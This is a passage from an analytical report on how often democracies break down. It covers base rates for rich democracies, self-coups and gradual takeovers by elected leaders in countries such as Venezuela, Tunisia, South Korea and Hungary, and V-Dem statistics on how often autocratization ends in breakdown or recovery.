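The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 1,076 country-years, the rule gives 0.28 percent. The blog post's 0.34 percent is slightly higher because its interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, which changes the 3 to 3.7.

Przeworski and Limongi's 736 country-years give an upper limit of 3/736, or 0.41 percent a year. Over ten years that compounds to 4 percent, and over thirty years to 11.5 percent. These are limits, and the true risk could be far lower. But someone who claims that a rich democracy has a 10 percent chance of breaking down within 30 years is not contradicting the record. (Allowing for the way they chose the threshold makes little difference. One breakdown in the 1,300 later country-years gives an upper limit of 0.36 percent.)

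The calculation assumes that the country-years are independent, but those from the same country are not. Switzerland had almost the same constitution, army, parties and neighbours in 1975 as in 1974, so a second year without a breakdown there adds little evidence. The 736 country-years come from only 32 democracies, an average of 23 years each.

If each of those democracies counts as one trial, the record is 0 breakdowns in 32, which is compatible with a risk of up to 9 percent per democracy over its roughly 23 years. That is still about 0.4 percent a year, so the upper limit on the average risk hardly changes. But an individual country's risk may be far from the average. If one rich democracy in twenty had a serious weakness, a sample of 32 would include no such country about a fifth of the time. A forecaster worried about a particular country because of something unusual in its politics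 has very few comparable cases, however many years without a breakdown the other countries contribute.

The 32 democracies were not independent cases either. Most were in the same alliance during the Cold War, and the record covers the same four decades for all of them. If something about that period protected them all, the record is weak evidence of what would happen in a different one.

The blog post allows for this by counting fewer independent country-years. It uses the rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has not happened in n trials as 1/(n + 2). This gives 0.1 percent with all 1,076 country-years and 3.7 percent with only 25 trials, one for each of the older democracies. The post uses a range of 0.2 to 1 percent, which corresponds to about 500 and 100 independent country-years respectively, and says it has no good way to choose.

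The top of that range is probably too high as an average. The data covered each of the 25 older democracies for about 43 years, and 3.7 percent over 43 years is again about 0.1 percent a year. One percent is easier to defend as a prior for a democracy in visible trouble. According to the post, it is easy to find plausible assumptions that would raise the risk for 2020 to 5 or 10 percent.

The table compares these estimates, assuming a constant hazard.

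| Estimate | Per year | Ten years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treisman, Lexical Index | 0.00002% | 0.0002% | 0.0006% |
| Przeworski, 1 in 1.8 million country-years | 0.00006% | 0.0006% | 0.002% |
| Treisman, Polity | 0.04% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Treisman, V-Dem | 0.07% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Upper limit from 0 breakdowns in 736 country-years | 0.41% | 4% | 11.5% |
| Treisman, loss of Freedom House's "free" rating | 0.6% | 6% | 17% |
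| Skeptonomics' preferred range | 0.2–1% | 2–10% | 6–26% |

The first two rows are claims about the far tail of a formula, and existing data cannot confirm them. The Polity and V-Dem rows seem to be reasonable priors for a rich, old democracy if nothing else is known about it.

### Close calls

The record of zero also depends on how researchers classify a few borderline cases, and on ignoring attempts that nearly worked.

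Greece fits the income pattern. When colonels seized power there in 1967, income per person was $3,176, about half of Argentina's in 1975. The date of the breakdown varies by index. Treisman's list of breakdowns under Polity's definition puts it in 1949, not 1967.

France in 1958 is harder to classify. Officers and settlers in Algiers rebelled against the government, paratroopers took Corsica, and under the threat of a landing near Paris, parliament handed power to Charles de Gaulle, who replaced the constitution. Polity codes this as a breakdown. Treisman leaves it out of a tally of how democracies end because it fits none of the categories, and Przeworski and Limongi do not list it among the democracies that fell at incomes above $3,000. France was richer in 1958 than any country on that list except Argentina, and apart from the German occupation it had been a democracy since the 1870s.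 Excluding foreign occupations, Treisman found no democracy that had broken down after more than 52 years. France could be an exception, depending on whether its years as a democracy are counted from the 1870s or from the end of the war.

Two other attempts failed. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop Algeria's independence, but their revolt collapsed within days. In February 1981, Spanish Civil Guards held parliament hostage overnight while a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Spain's income had reached $7,390 by 1976, so 1981 counts as a year above the threshold without a breakdown, the same as a year with no coup attempt. If the Spanish plotters had a one-in-four chance of success (an invented figure), that attempt alone would imply an average risk of about 0.03 percent a year across the 736 country-years, which is still low but some 600 times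 Przeworski's estimate. Spain's wealth had not prevented the attempt, but its democracy was also very new and lacked the protection of a long record.

Thailand's army overthrew elected governments in 2006 and 2014. Przeworski counts only the second as an exception to the income rule, presumably because the country was poorer in 2006. Neither coup contradicts the finding about age, since the last coup before 2006 was in 1991, and the democracy that fell in 2014 was only about six years old.

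None of these six events was a clear breakdown of a democracy that was both rich and long-established, and France in 1958 came closest.

### Predictors and causes

Income may predict democratic survival without causing it. Some older difference between countries could have made certain of them both rich and democratic. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2004) tested for this in *Income and Democracy* using country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline and so remove every difference between countries that stays constant over time. The method tests whether Colombia, for example, becomes more democratic as it grows richer, rather than whether the United States is both richer and more democratic than Colombia.

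The link between income and democracy disappeared once they added fixed effects, both in the decades after the Second World War and over the whole twentieth century. They got the same result when they looked only at the part of income predicted by past saving rates or by trading partners' incomes. Their preferred explanation is that countries set off on different political and economic paths at certain moments in the last 500 years, such as colonization, and that some of those paths led to both wealth and democracy.

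Most of this evidence concerns how democratic countries are, while the question here is whether existing democracies survive. But Acemoglu and colleagues say that a companion paper looked at moves into and out of democracy separately and found no effect of income on either. Another weakness is that countries that were rich and fully democratic throughout contribute almost nothing to a fixed-effects estimate, even though their stability is what needs explaining. Treisman notes that other researchers, using different methods, have found that development does affect democracy, and the dispute continues.

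Treisman replies that a forecast can use a variable that isn't a cause, just as a barometer predicts storms without producing them. Income can identify safe democracies even if something correlated with it is what protects them. This is a good answer for a forecast about next year in a world much like last year's.

Income predicts the survival of democracy less well when conditions change, because it is a useful predictor only while it accompanies whatever protects democracy. Nobody knows for certain what that is. Przeworski and Limongi describe, without endorsing it as a general law, an old theory that rulers lose the ability to govern by command in a developed economy because production comes to depend on the active cooperation of employees. If something similar also protects democracies, a country where machines did most of the work could be richer than any in the sample and have lost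 that protection. Treisman's model would still predict a lower risk of breakdown there because of the higher income.

Political change could also break the link between development and democratic survival. Kaufman warns that the link will not necessarily hold in future, and Przeworski suggests in a 2021 article that polarization might matter little up to a certain level of prosperity and a great deal above it. Existing data would not show this, because few countries have been above that level for long.

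Przeworski no longer seems to treat the estimate of 1 in 1.8 million as a guide to events. In his 2025 diary he admits that neither his theory nor his statistics had equipped him to understand what was happening in the United States. In the 2026 interview he calls American democracy "truly in danger", though he maintains that the income finding still holds. Someone who started from 1 in 1.8 million would need evidence about 18,000 times as likely to appear if a breakdown were coming as if it were not, to reach a probability of 1 percent.

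## Self-coups and the gradual removal of checks by elected leaders

A democracy's age seems to protect it from military coups but not from takeovers by its own elected leaders. Since the Cold War, these takeovers have become the most common way for democracies to end. They include self-coups, which are sudden and illegal, and executive aggrandizement, which is gradual and often legal.

In 2009, Niger's constitutional court ruled against President Mamadou Tandja's plan to stay in office, so he dissolved the court and held a referendum anyway. That was a self-coup, with a specific date and a clear breach of the law. Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, also wanted another term. In 2016, voters rejected his bid to run again, but his party appealed to the constitutional court, which lifted the term limits the next year. John Chin and Joe Wright, two of the political scientists behind the Colpus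 dataset, discussed the Bolivian case in Asia Times in December 2024. They accept that such a change may damage democracy but do not count it as a self-coup, because the procedure was constitutional.

This test depends on who sits on the courts. A president who has already filled the constitutional court with loyalists can get its approval for something that would otherwise count as a self-coup. Successful aggrandizement may therefore reduce the number of recorded self-coups without making democracy safer.

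### How backsliding changed form

Bermeo (2016) argued in *On Democratic Backsliding* that the most blatant attacks on democracy had become rarer since the Cold War, while subtler ones persisted or spread. Fraud on election day gave way to harassment and manipulation long before the vote. "Promissory coups", in which soldiers seize power and promise to hold elections soon, rose from 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards, but they almost never brought the promised improvements in democracy.

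Among elected leaders, aggrandizement replaced what Bermeo calls executive coups, in which a leader suspends the constitution outright. (Davidson uses "executive coup" for gradual takeovers instead.) Bermeo counted five executive coups in the 1990s, in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti. Between 2000 and 2013 there was only one in a democracy, Tandja's in Niger.

Bermeo's main example of aggrandizement is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whose party won power in 2002. Voters or an elected majority backed each of the following changes. A 2004 change to the penal code let prosecutors charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. In 2010, voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name 14 of the 17 constitutional court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the judiciary, and within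 six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

Self-coups could have become more common even if the kind Bermeo described remained rare. Chin and Wright found that a third of all self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1946 had occurred in the past decade. Bermeo's count stopped in 2013, before most of that decade, and used a narrower definition. Only about one in five of the leaders on Chin and Wright's list suspended or annulled the constitution.

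### Counts and success rates

Totals vary because researchers count different things. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) covers both sudden and gradual expansions of power, in autocracies as well as democracies, so it groups Xi Jinping's growing authority in China with Viktor Orbán's in Hungary. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) counts only rapid, illegitimate moves. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024) counts only leaders who refuse to hand over power when they are supposed to, so shutting down parliament in mid-term would not qualify by itself.

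| Source | What it counts | Period | Events | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baturo and Tolstrup | Takeovers by incumbents, sudden or gradual, in any regime | 1918–2019 | 495 | 4.9 |
| Goldsmith | Self-coups in any regime | 1950–2022 | 147 | 2.0 |
| Zhu | Attempts to overstay a term | 1945–2024 | 110 | 1.4 |
| Chin and Wright | Self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders | 1945–2024 | 46 | 0.6 |

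Goldsmith excluded another 90 incidents that did not fully meet the criteria, and including them would raise the total by about 60 percent. Only 279 leaders carried out the 495 takeovers that Baturo and Tolstrup counted, so forecasts of how many leaders do this should use the smaller number.

Chin and Wright's count is the best match for a question about a democracy. There have been very roughly 4,500 democratic country-years since 1945, so 46 attempts is about 1 per 100 country-years. About a third of the attempts came in the past decade, when there were around 90 democracies. That implies about 1.7 per 100, twice the rate in earlier decades. The growing number of democracies therefore doesn't fully explain the increase, though the recent rate is based on only about 15 events.

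More than four in five of these attempts succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. With only 46 cases, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent, but even 67 percent is well above half. Under Zhu's narrower definition, the rate is a similar 79 percent (87 of 110 attempts). Both figures may be too high, because a president who drops the idea after learning that the generals will refuse probably doesn't appear in the data.

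In *Polarization versus Democracy*, Svolik (2019) examined every case from 1973 to 2018 in which Freedom House downgraded a country it had rated "free" or "partly free". Of 197 downgrades, 88 (45 percent) were executive takeovers by incumbents and 46 (23 percent) were military coups. Most of the rest involved political instability, civil conflict or further repression by unelected rulers. Executive takeovers were only slightly more common than coups before the 1990s, but they have accounted for about four in five democratic breakdowns since the 2000s.

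In Svolik's earlier data, which covered 1789 to 2008, coups outnumbered takeovers by elected leaders two to one. Most of those years came before the recent shift toward takeovers. The newer list also uses a looser standard, under which a fall from "free" to "partly free" is enough, as with Hungary's downgrade in 2019.

Chin and Wright describe self-coups as the leading cause of democratic breakdown since the early 1990s, but slower takeovers must account for much of the total. They list 46 self-coup attempts in all. Even if every attempt had succeeded and led to a different one of Svolik's 88 takeovers, the other 42 would have involved no self-coup.

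### Why incumbents start with an advantage

Officers who plan a coup have to secretly persuade other people to disobey the government. A president attempting a self-coup can summon the defence minister to an ordinary meeting and give an order through the normal chain of command. Soldiers are used to obeying such orders, and those who refuse risk punishment for insubordination if they have misjudged the law.

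Incumbents can also choose many of the people they would order to carry out a self-coup. Scholars generally agree that a self-coup needs at least the tacit support of the security forces, according to an analysis by the German research institute GIGA. A leader can build that support over several years by promoting loyal officers. The leader can likewise appoint loyal people to the courts and the election commission, which would have to declare the move illegal.

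Another advantage of aggrandizement is that it may never be clear when the leader has crossed a line. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, studied 16 countries and concluded that small steps divide and disorient the opposition. Some opponents want to resist immediately and others want to wait for the next election, and no single step seems serious enough to settle the argument. Haggard and Kaufman also emphasize control of the legislature, which lets a leader change the rules legally.

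### Venezuela: a slow takeover

Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela in 1999, when the country was one of the richest and longest-lived democracies in Latin America. Support for democracy remained high throughout the 2000s, when, according to Svolik, 70 to 90 percent of Venezuelans agreed, for example, that it was the best system of government despite its problems.

Chávez began in 1999 by asking voters to approve an assembly to write a new constitution. His supporters won nearly all its seats. The constitution, which voters approved that December, lengthened the presidential term, allowed immediate re-election and abolished the Senate. In 2004 the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32, which let Chávez's allies fill the new seats. The opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative election and lost all its seats. In 2007 the government refused to renew the broadcasting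 licence of RCTV, a major television channel critical of Chávez.

Voters could still stop Chávez at that point, and in December 2007 they narrowly rejected a package of constitutional changes that would have ended presidential term limits. In 2009 he held another referendum on term limits and won. His best-known entry in lists of coups is the one of April 2002, when officers removed him from power for two days.

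After Chávez died in 2013, Nicolás Maduro took over and was less popular. The opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the legislature in 2015, but the supreme court blocked its laws. In March 2017 the court assumed the legislature's powers, and the head of the Organization of American States called this a self-coup. The court partly retreated within days, but that summer Maduro created a new assembly that bypassed the legislature.

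The government thus turned to more openly illegal measures once it could no longer win elections. Baturo and Tolstrup cite Chávez's Venezuela to show why researchers should study democracies and autocracies together, since a long takeover can begin in one and continue in the other. A dataset limited to democracies would leave out the later steps.

Venezuela is also a disputed exception to the rule that wealthy democracies survive. Liddiard, in *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?*, lists it with Turkey among the wealthiest democracies ever to revert to autocracy. Przeworski does not count either country as an exception, so the number of exceptions depends on how researchers classify gradual takeovers.

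### Tunisia: a self-coup that held

On July 25, 2021, after a day of protests against the government, President Kais Saied dismissed Tunisia's prime minister and suspended parliament. He cited the constitution's article on emergencies, but it required parliament to stay in session. There was no constitutional court to rule on the dispute because politicians had failed to agree on its members since adopting the constitution in 2014.

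Soldiers blocked the entrance to parliament and turned away its speaker, while crowds celebrated in the streets. Many Tunisians blamed parliament for years of economic trouble and for the government's handling of the pandemic. In September, Saied began to rule by decree, and in February 2022 he dissolved the council that oversaw the judiciary. That March, more than half the members of parliament met online and voted to annul the emergency measures, and Saied dissolved parliament the same day.

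In July 2022, voters approved a new constitution with a much stronger presidency, in a referendum with only about 30 percent turnout. The self-coup had taken a day, but Saied needed another year to turn it into a new political system, and by then parliament and the judiciary were too weak to stop him. He won re-election in 2024 with about 90 percent of the vote, after the authorities had jailed or disqualified most serious rivals.

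### South Korea: a self-coup that failed within hours

South Korea had been a democracy since 1987 and was far richer than Tunisia when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024. The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had been blocking his agenda. Yoon sent soldiers to occupy its building and arrest leading politicians. According to Links' *South Korea*, lawmakers voted to repeal martial law at 1:02 a.m., 153 minutes after the announcement.

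Yoon had loyal supporters in important military posts, including the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, and the head of military counterintelligence, Yeo In-hyung. But the plan also required the cooperation, or at least the inaction, of many other people:

- **Lawmakers** got past soldiers and police to reach the chamber. All 190 who were present voted against martial law, including 18 of the 108 members of Yoon's own party.
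- **Parliamentary and party staff** resisted the soldiers inside the building while protesters gathered outside.
- **Some soldiers and officials** held back. A deputy head of the intelligence service testified to having ignored a request to help track down politicians, and the Constitutional Court later found that many soldiers and police had carried out their orders only passively.

The constitution helped because it clearly requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly, 151 of its 300 members, demands it. If the soldiers and police had kept out 40 of the 190 lawmakers who got in, the Assembly would have fallen short of a majority. According to GIGA's analysis, a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded.

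Chin and Wright found it very unusual that Yoon had apparently not secured the support of party leaders before attempting his self-coup. They also attribute his failure to South Korea's decades of democracy, and contrast it with the successful self-coups of Park Chung-hee in 1972 and Chun Doo-hwan in 1980. But one failed attempt is weak evidence that a long democratic record protects a country from its own leaders.

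A failed self-coup usually ends the leader's career. Chin and Wright found only one leader who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed attempt, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, and he had to accept early elections in 1996. The Assembly voted to impeach Yoon within two weeks of his attempt, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025.

Courts have since imposed several prison sentences on Yoon. In February 2026 he was sentenced to life for insurrection, and he appealed. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that in July the court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for violating cabinet members' right to deliberate on martial law, falsifying the proclamation and using presidential guards to resist arrest.

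In a third case, prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On December 4, 2026, an appeals court reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Kim Yong-hyun also received 23 years, and Yeo received 10. Zhu argues that failed attempts to overstay a term generally bring milder consequences than failed coups, but Yoon's punishment shows that the consequences of a failed self-coup can be just as severe.

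### Why voters tolerate it

Aggrandizement takes years, so voters usually have several chances to remove the leader. Erdoğan had been in power for more than a decade when Freedom House first rated Turkey "not free" in 2018. Svolik argues that voters may keep such a leader because they value democracy but care more about other things. In a polarized country, voters can punish a leader for undemocratic behaviour only by voting for a party whose policies they detest.

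Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, express this as a simple model. A voter's score for a candidate falls with the square of the distance between their positions on policy, multiplied by a weight α. It falls by a further amount δ if the candidate acts undemocratically. When both candidates respect democracy, the dividing line between their supporters lies halfway between their platforms. If one of them does not, the line moves towards that candidate:

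shift in the dividing line = δ / (2α × distance between the platforms)

Suppose voters are spread evenly along a policy scale from 0 to 10, with α = 1 and δ = 4 (invented figures). If the candidates stand at 4 and 6 and one of them behaves undemocratically, the line dividing their supporters moves by 1 point and that candidate loses 10 percent of the electorate. If they stand at 2 and 8, the line moves by a third of a point and the candidate loses about 3 percent. The loss is smaller because voters find the alternative less acceptable, even though they care about democracy just as much.

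To test the model, Graham and Svolik asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates with randomly assigned parties, policies and personal characteristics. Some candidates also held an undemocratic position, such as reducing the number of polling stations in areas that supported the other party. These candidates lost an average of 11.7 percent of their vote share. The loss was only 3.5 percent with the combinations of party and policy typical of real elections. About 13 percent of respondents were willing to abandon their own party's candidate for violating democratic principles.

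A loss of 3.5 percent would defeat a candidate otherwise heading for 51 percent of the vote, but it would not have threatened Chávez, Orbán or Erdoğan at their most popular, when they typically led their main rivals by 10 points or more.

Choices between invented candidates may not reflect real votes, so Graham and Svolik also studied a 2017 congressional election in Montana. One of the main candidates assaulted a journalist the night before the vote. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those of people who voted after hearing the news. The assault reduced the candidate's support only in politically moderate precincts, and the candidate still won the election.

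Svolik ran a similar experiment in Venezuela in 2016. Respondents chose between a left-wing candidate who would keep the biased electoral commission and a right-wing one who would replace it with an independent body. A narrow majority preferred the reformer, but most left-wing respondents did not.

The main objection is that voters may not think they are giving up any democracy. In *Rationalizing Democracy*, Krishnarajan (2022) showed about 3,300 Americans descriptions of politicians' behaviour that varied in the policy involved and in whether the politician broke democratic rules. People judged undemocratic behaviour much less harshly when they agreed with the policy. Right-wing respondents rated undemocratic acts by right-wing politicians as at least as democratic as ordinary acts by left-wing ones, and the bias was equally strong among left-wing respondents. Experiments with more than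 28,000 people in 22 democracies produced similar results, although the bias was less common in old, well-functioning democracies.

Graham and Svolik found that the vast majority of their respondents could recognize undemocratic practices. But people may recognize a violation in general and still excuse it when their own side benefits. Both accounts predict that a leader's supporters will rarely switch sides, so the disagreement matters less for a forecast than for understanding what might change their minds. A more moderate opposition would help if Svolik is right, because supporters would give up less of what they want by voting for it. Krishnarajan's account implies that they first have to accept that their own side has done something undemocratic.

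In three experiments reported in *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments* (Aarslew 2026), few Americans would vote against their party after learning that it had undermined an election, but many felt less attached to it. The effect appeared mainly when the information came from a source on their own side.

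## How often democratic decline ends in autocracy

Elected leaders who remove checks on their power one at a time leave few dated events for researchers to count. To calculate how often democratic declines of this kind end in autocracy, researchers must first decide when each one began and whether it is over. V-Dem's researchers do this with a set of rules called Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT). Maerz, Edgell and colleagues applied the rules to V-Dem's data for 1900 to 2019 in *Episodes of regime transformation*.

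### How the rules find an episode

The rules use V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 1 on their elections and on freedoms such as expression and association. A possible decline begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year. It counts as an episode of autocratization if the falls add up to at least 0.10. The episode is over once one of these things happens:

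- the score goes five years without falling further;
- it rises by 0.03 or more in a single year;
- it rises by a total of 0.10 over five years.

Suppose a country's score starts at 0.80 and falls by 0.03 a year. After three years it has lost 0.09 and is not yet listed. After four years it has lost 0.12, and the researchers list it and date the episode from the first fall. Slow declines can therefore go unlisted for a long time. Cambodia was first listed in the data for 2025, but its decline began about a decade earlier.

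A democracy counts as having broken down if it falls below V-Dem's line between democracy and autocracy and then stops holding multiparty elections, holds an election that is not free and fair, or remains an electoral autocracy for five years. The second condition keeps brief dips from counting. India fell below the line in the 1970s but recovered in time, so Maerz and colleagues record a "preempted" breakdown.

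Turkey is an example of how these rules work. There is evidence that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party began intimidating journalists almost as soon as it won power in 2002, but the ERT episode starts in 2007. Turkey became an autocracy in 2014, the year after the government's crackdown on the Gezi Park protests. The episode ended when Turkey's score later stopped falling, so V-Dem no longer lists the country as autocratizing, although it is still an autocracy.

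### The count for 2025

Nord and colleagues found that 44 countries were autocratizing in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. These countries contain 41 percent of the world's people. Another 18 countries were democratizing in 2025, down from a peak of 73 in 1992.

The number of autocratizing countries has fallen slightly from a record 50 in 2021, but this is weak evidence of improvement. Eleven countries left the list in the latest data, and only four (Gabon, Lebanon, Mauritius and South Korea) left for encouraging reasons. Most of the others had merely stopped getting worse. The count for 2025 may also rise later, because the researchers backdate slow declines once they pass the 0.10 threshold.

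Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began. Fifteen of those democracies (54 percent) have already broken down. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to autocratize is more likely to break down than to survive.

The share is higher for "Bell-turns", the report's term for declines that begin within five years of a period of democratization. Of the 20 countries in this group, 14 were democracies at some point, and ten of those have broken down (the report's figure is 70 percent). Subtracting these from the total leaves 14 other declining democracies, of which five, or 36 percent, have broken down, including Hungary, Serbia and Mexico. This second group is the closer match for an established democracy, but 14 cases are very few, and at least five of the nine democracies that have not broken down were added to the list only this year.

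### Testing the 54 percent

The 28 democracies are a snapshot of declines that were still going on in 2025, and this distorts the result in several ways.

Eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list this year or last, so it is too early to count them as survivals. Statisticians call such cases censored, because the observation stops before the outcome is known. Hungary's decline began after 2009, but V-Dem did not class the country as an autocracy until 2018. If every declining democracy had a 15 percent chance of breaking down each year (an invented figure), 28 percent would break down within two years and 73 percent within eight. Leaving out the eight recent survivors would raise the breakdown rate to 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. That is probably too high, since it leaves out recent cases only if they survived.

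The snapshot also leaves out countries whose decline has ended, whether in recovery, as in Poland and Brazil, or in breakdown, as in Turkey. Nine former democracies are now in what V-Dem calls a U-turn, in which a decline gives way to democratization within five years. Five of them recovered before breaking down, and four broke down first. Adding these nine to the 28 gives 19 breakdowns in 37 declines, or 51 percent, so including the current recoveries changes the rate little. Adding finished breakdowns like Turkey's would raise it.

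A better estimate counts only declines with a known outcome. Maerz and colleagues found 84 completed declines in democracies between 1900 and 2019, and 65 of them (77 percent) ended in breakdown. Another 11 were unfinished in 2019. Including them, the breakdown rate would be 68 percent if democracy survived in all 11 cases and 80 percent if it broke down in all of them.

Snapshots can also mislead in the other direction. Nord and colleagues report a 70 percent success rate for autocracies that start to democratize, because seven of the ten now doing so have become democracies. Maerz and colleagues found that only 39 percent of completed attempts since 1900 succeeded. Many attempts reversed within a few years, and a list of current attempts leaves out those that have already failed.

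*How Democracies Prevail*, by Vanessa Boese and colleagues (2021), uses the same episodes but separates two stages of democratic resilience, avoiding a substantial decline and surviving one that has started. Boese and colleagues found that democracies had usually avoided such declines, but that only about one in five survived once a decline had started. They counted 59 declines since 1993, of which 36 had led to breakdown by the end of their data.

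| Declines in democracies | Cases | Ended in breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing in 2025, Nord and colleagues | 28 | 54% |
| Of these, soon after democratization | 14 | 71% |
| Of these, all others | 14 | 36% |
| Since 1993, including unfinished declines, Boese and colleagues | 59 | 61% |
| Completed, 1900–2019, Maerz and colleagues | 84 | 77% |

There were very roughly 2,400 democratic country-years between 1993 and 2019, so Boese and colleagues' counts imply that a decline began in about 2.5 of every 100 country-years and a breakdown followed in about 1.5. These rates are averages over all democracies, most of them poorer or younger than the ones that people making forecasts about AI usually have in mind.

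In their analysis, richer democracies were less likely to start declining, but once a decline was under way, wealth made no detectable difference to whether they survived. Strong courts helped democracies both avoid decline and survive it. If this is right, the very low breakdown rates for rich democracies are a poor prior for one that is already in decline. However, few rich democracies have ever declined this far, so the evidence on whether wealth helps them survive is thin.

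The 77 percent figure has its own weaknesses as a forecast. A country enters the data only after losing 0.10, so a democracy that lost 0.08 and recovered counts as having had no decline. The figure also mixes gradual takeovers with sudden ones. Maerz and colleagues found that, since 1946, more than a third of the declines that ended in breakdown included at least one coup, while the others included no successful coups. Soldiers therefore carried out some of the 65 breakdowns, often near the end of a decline that someone else had begun. A forecaster interested only in elected leaders would need a separate rate.

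### How often countries recover

Democratic breakdown is often temporary. V-Dem's 2025 policy brief on U-turns finds that 46 percent of declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 led to a breakdown that the country then reversed. The reversal usually came within about five years of the start of the decline. Recovery before breakdown is much rarer, at 11 percent, according to Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary of the brief.

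Over the last 30 years, countries restored democracy after 54 percent of breakdowns. (The match with the other 54 percent is a coincidence.) These recoveries make up 42 percent of all declines in democracies. Together the figures imply that about 78 percent of declines led to breakdown, very close to Maerz and colleagues' rate, and that about 36 percent led to a breakdown without a quick recovery. Some of the latest breakdowns may still be reversed, so the 36 percent could fall.

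*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of a "U-turn", a decline closely followed by, and linked to, democratization. A later count classes 102 of 198 episodes since 1900 as U-turns, or 52 percent, and the *Democracy Report* puts the rate at roughly 70 percent for the current wave of autocratization. These rates are more optimistic, but they include declines that began in autocracies, where a reversal may only restore a milder autocracy. Nord and colleagues call Tunisia a "technical" U-turn because its score rose when elections resumed after Kais Saied's self-coup, even though the elections were designed to legitimize his rule.

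Recoveries may also be short. The Vox article *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025) compares the research on those 102 turnarounds with a second team's study of countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994. The second team found that nearly 90 percent of these countries failed to keep their restored level of democracy for even five years. The two results are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because the first is about whether countries recover and the second is about whether the recovery lasts. In Zambia, for example, the opposition won the 2021 election, and V-Dem classed the country as a democracy again the next year. By 2025 it was an autocracy again, though close to the dividing line.

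Poland and Brazil recovered without first becoming autocracies, and in both countries the leader's opponents could still win a national election. Poland's decline began in 2015 under the Law and Justice party and stopped when a broad coalition won the 2023 election. By 2025 Poland's score on the Liberal Democracy Index, which combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive and civil liberties, had risen by 0.228 but was still below its 2015 level. The new government has found some of its predecessor's changes hard to undo. Brazil's decline began with the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff and sped up under Jair Bolsonaro, who lost the 2022 election to a candidate backed by nine parties. A court later convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup.

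### Hungary's 2026 election

Among countries on the 2025 list outside the Bell-turn group, Hungary had the largest decline, losing 0.451 on the Liberal Democracy Index since 2009. V-Dem had classed Hungary as an autocracy for eight years when the country held a parliamentary election on April 12, 2026. Viktor Orbán lost to the Tisza party of Péter Magyar, a former insider from Orbán's party, and conceded the same night. Turnout was 79 percent, the highest since Hungary's transition to democracy in 1990.

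Tisza took 53 percent of the party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats. The electoral system gives the largest party a much larger share of seats than of votes, which had helped Orbán for years and helped the opposition in 2026. Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) notes that a two-thirds majority allows the new government to amend the constitution, a power Orbán had used to rewrite it.

The result is compatible with V-Dem's classification of Hungary as an autocracy, because the rulers of electoral autocracies sometimes lose elections, as Zambia's did in 2021. It could also mean that the classification was wrong. On Adam Przeworski's definition, Hungary never stopped being a democracy. Even if V-Dem soon rates Hungary a democracy again, the country's breakdown will stay in the ERT data, since it spent more than five years below V-Dem's threshold for democracy. Hungary would then count as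 a reversal after breakdown and leave the list of ongoing declines. The 54 percent would become 14 out of 27, or 52 percent, although the chance that a decline leads to breakdown would not have changed.

Magyar's government soon faced the problem that Poland's had. Orbán's appointees still held important posts, and removing them quickly meant using methods like Orbán's. In June, parliament adopted a retroactive eight-year limit on serving as prime minister, which in practice bars Orbán from returning, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). The government then proposed another amendment that would end President Tamás Sulyok's term and make constitutional court judges retire at 70, then the age of the court's president, Péter Polt.

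Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepted that the government had a mandate to repair the damage but objected that the public had only five days to comment. It compared the retirement rule to Orbán's own move in 2011, when his government forced out senior judges by lowering their retirement age to 62. The EU's highest court found that change unlawful. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considered the dismissal of Sulyok and Polt dangerous but necessary. By September many Hungarians broadly supported the government's efforts to reverse Orbán's changes, though analysts warned of a backlash, according to Hanson (2026), in *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?*

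V-Dem's experts will have to decide how to score these changes, because counting laws or dismissals can't show whether the courts have become more or less independent. Removing a constitutional court president by changing the retirement age weakens the court's independence in one sense, but it may also strengthen it if the court had been serving the previous ruling party.

### Whether the experts have become gloomier

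Much of V-Dem's data depends on judgments of this kind, and some political scientists doubt that the judgments have stayed consistent over time. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng 2023) instead used indicators that require little or no judgment, such as how well incumbents do in elections and how many journalists are killed. It found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade.

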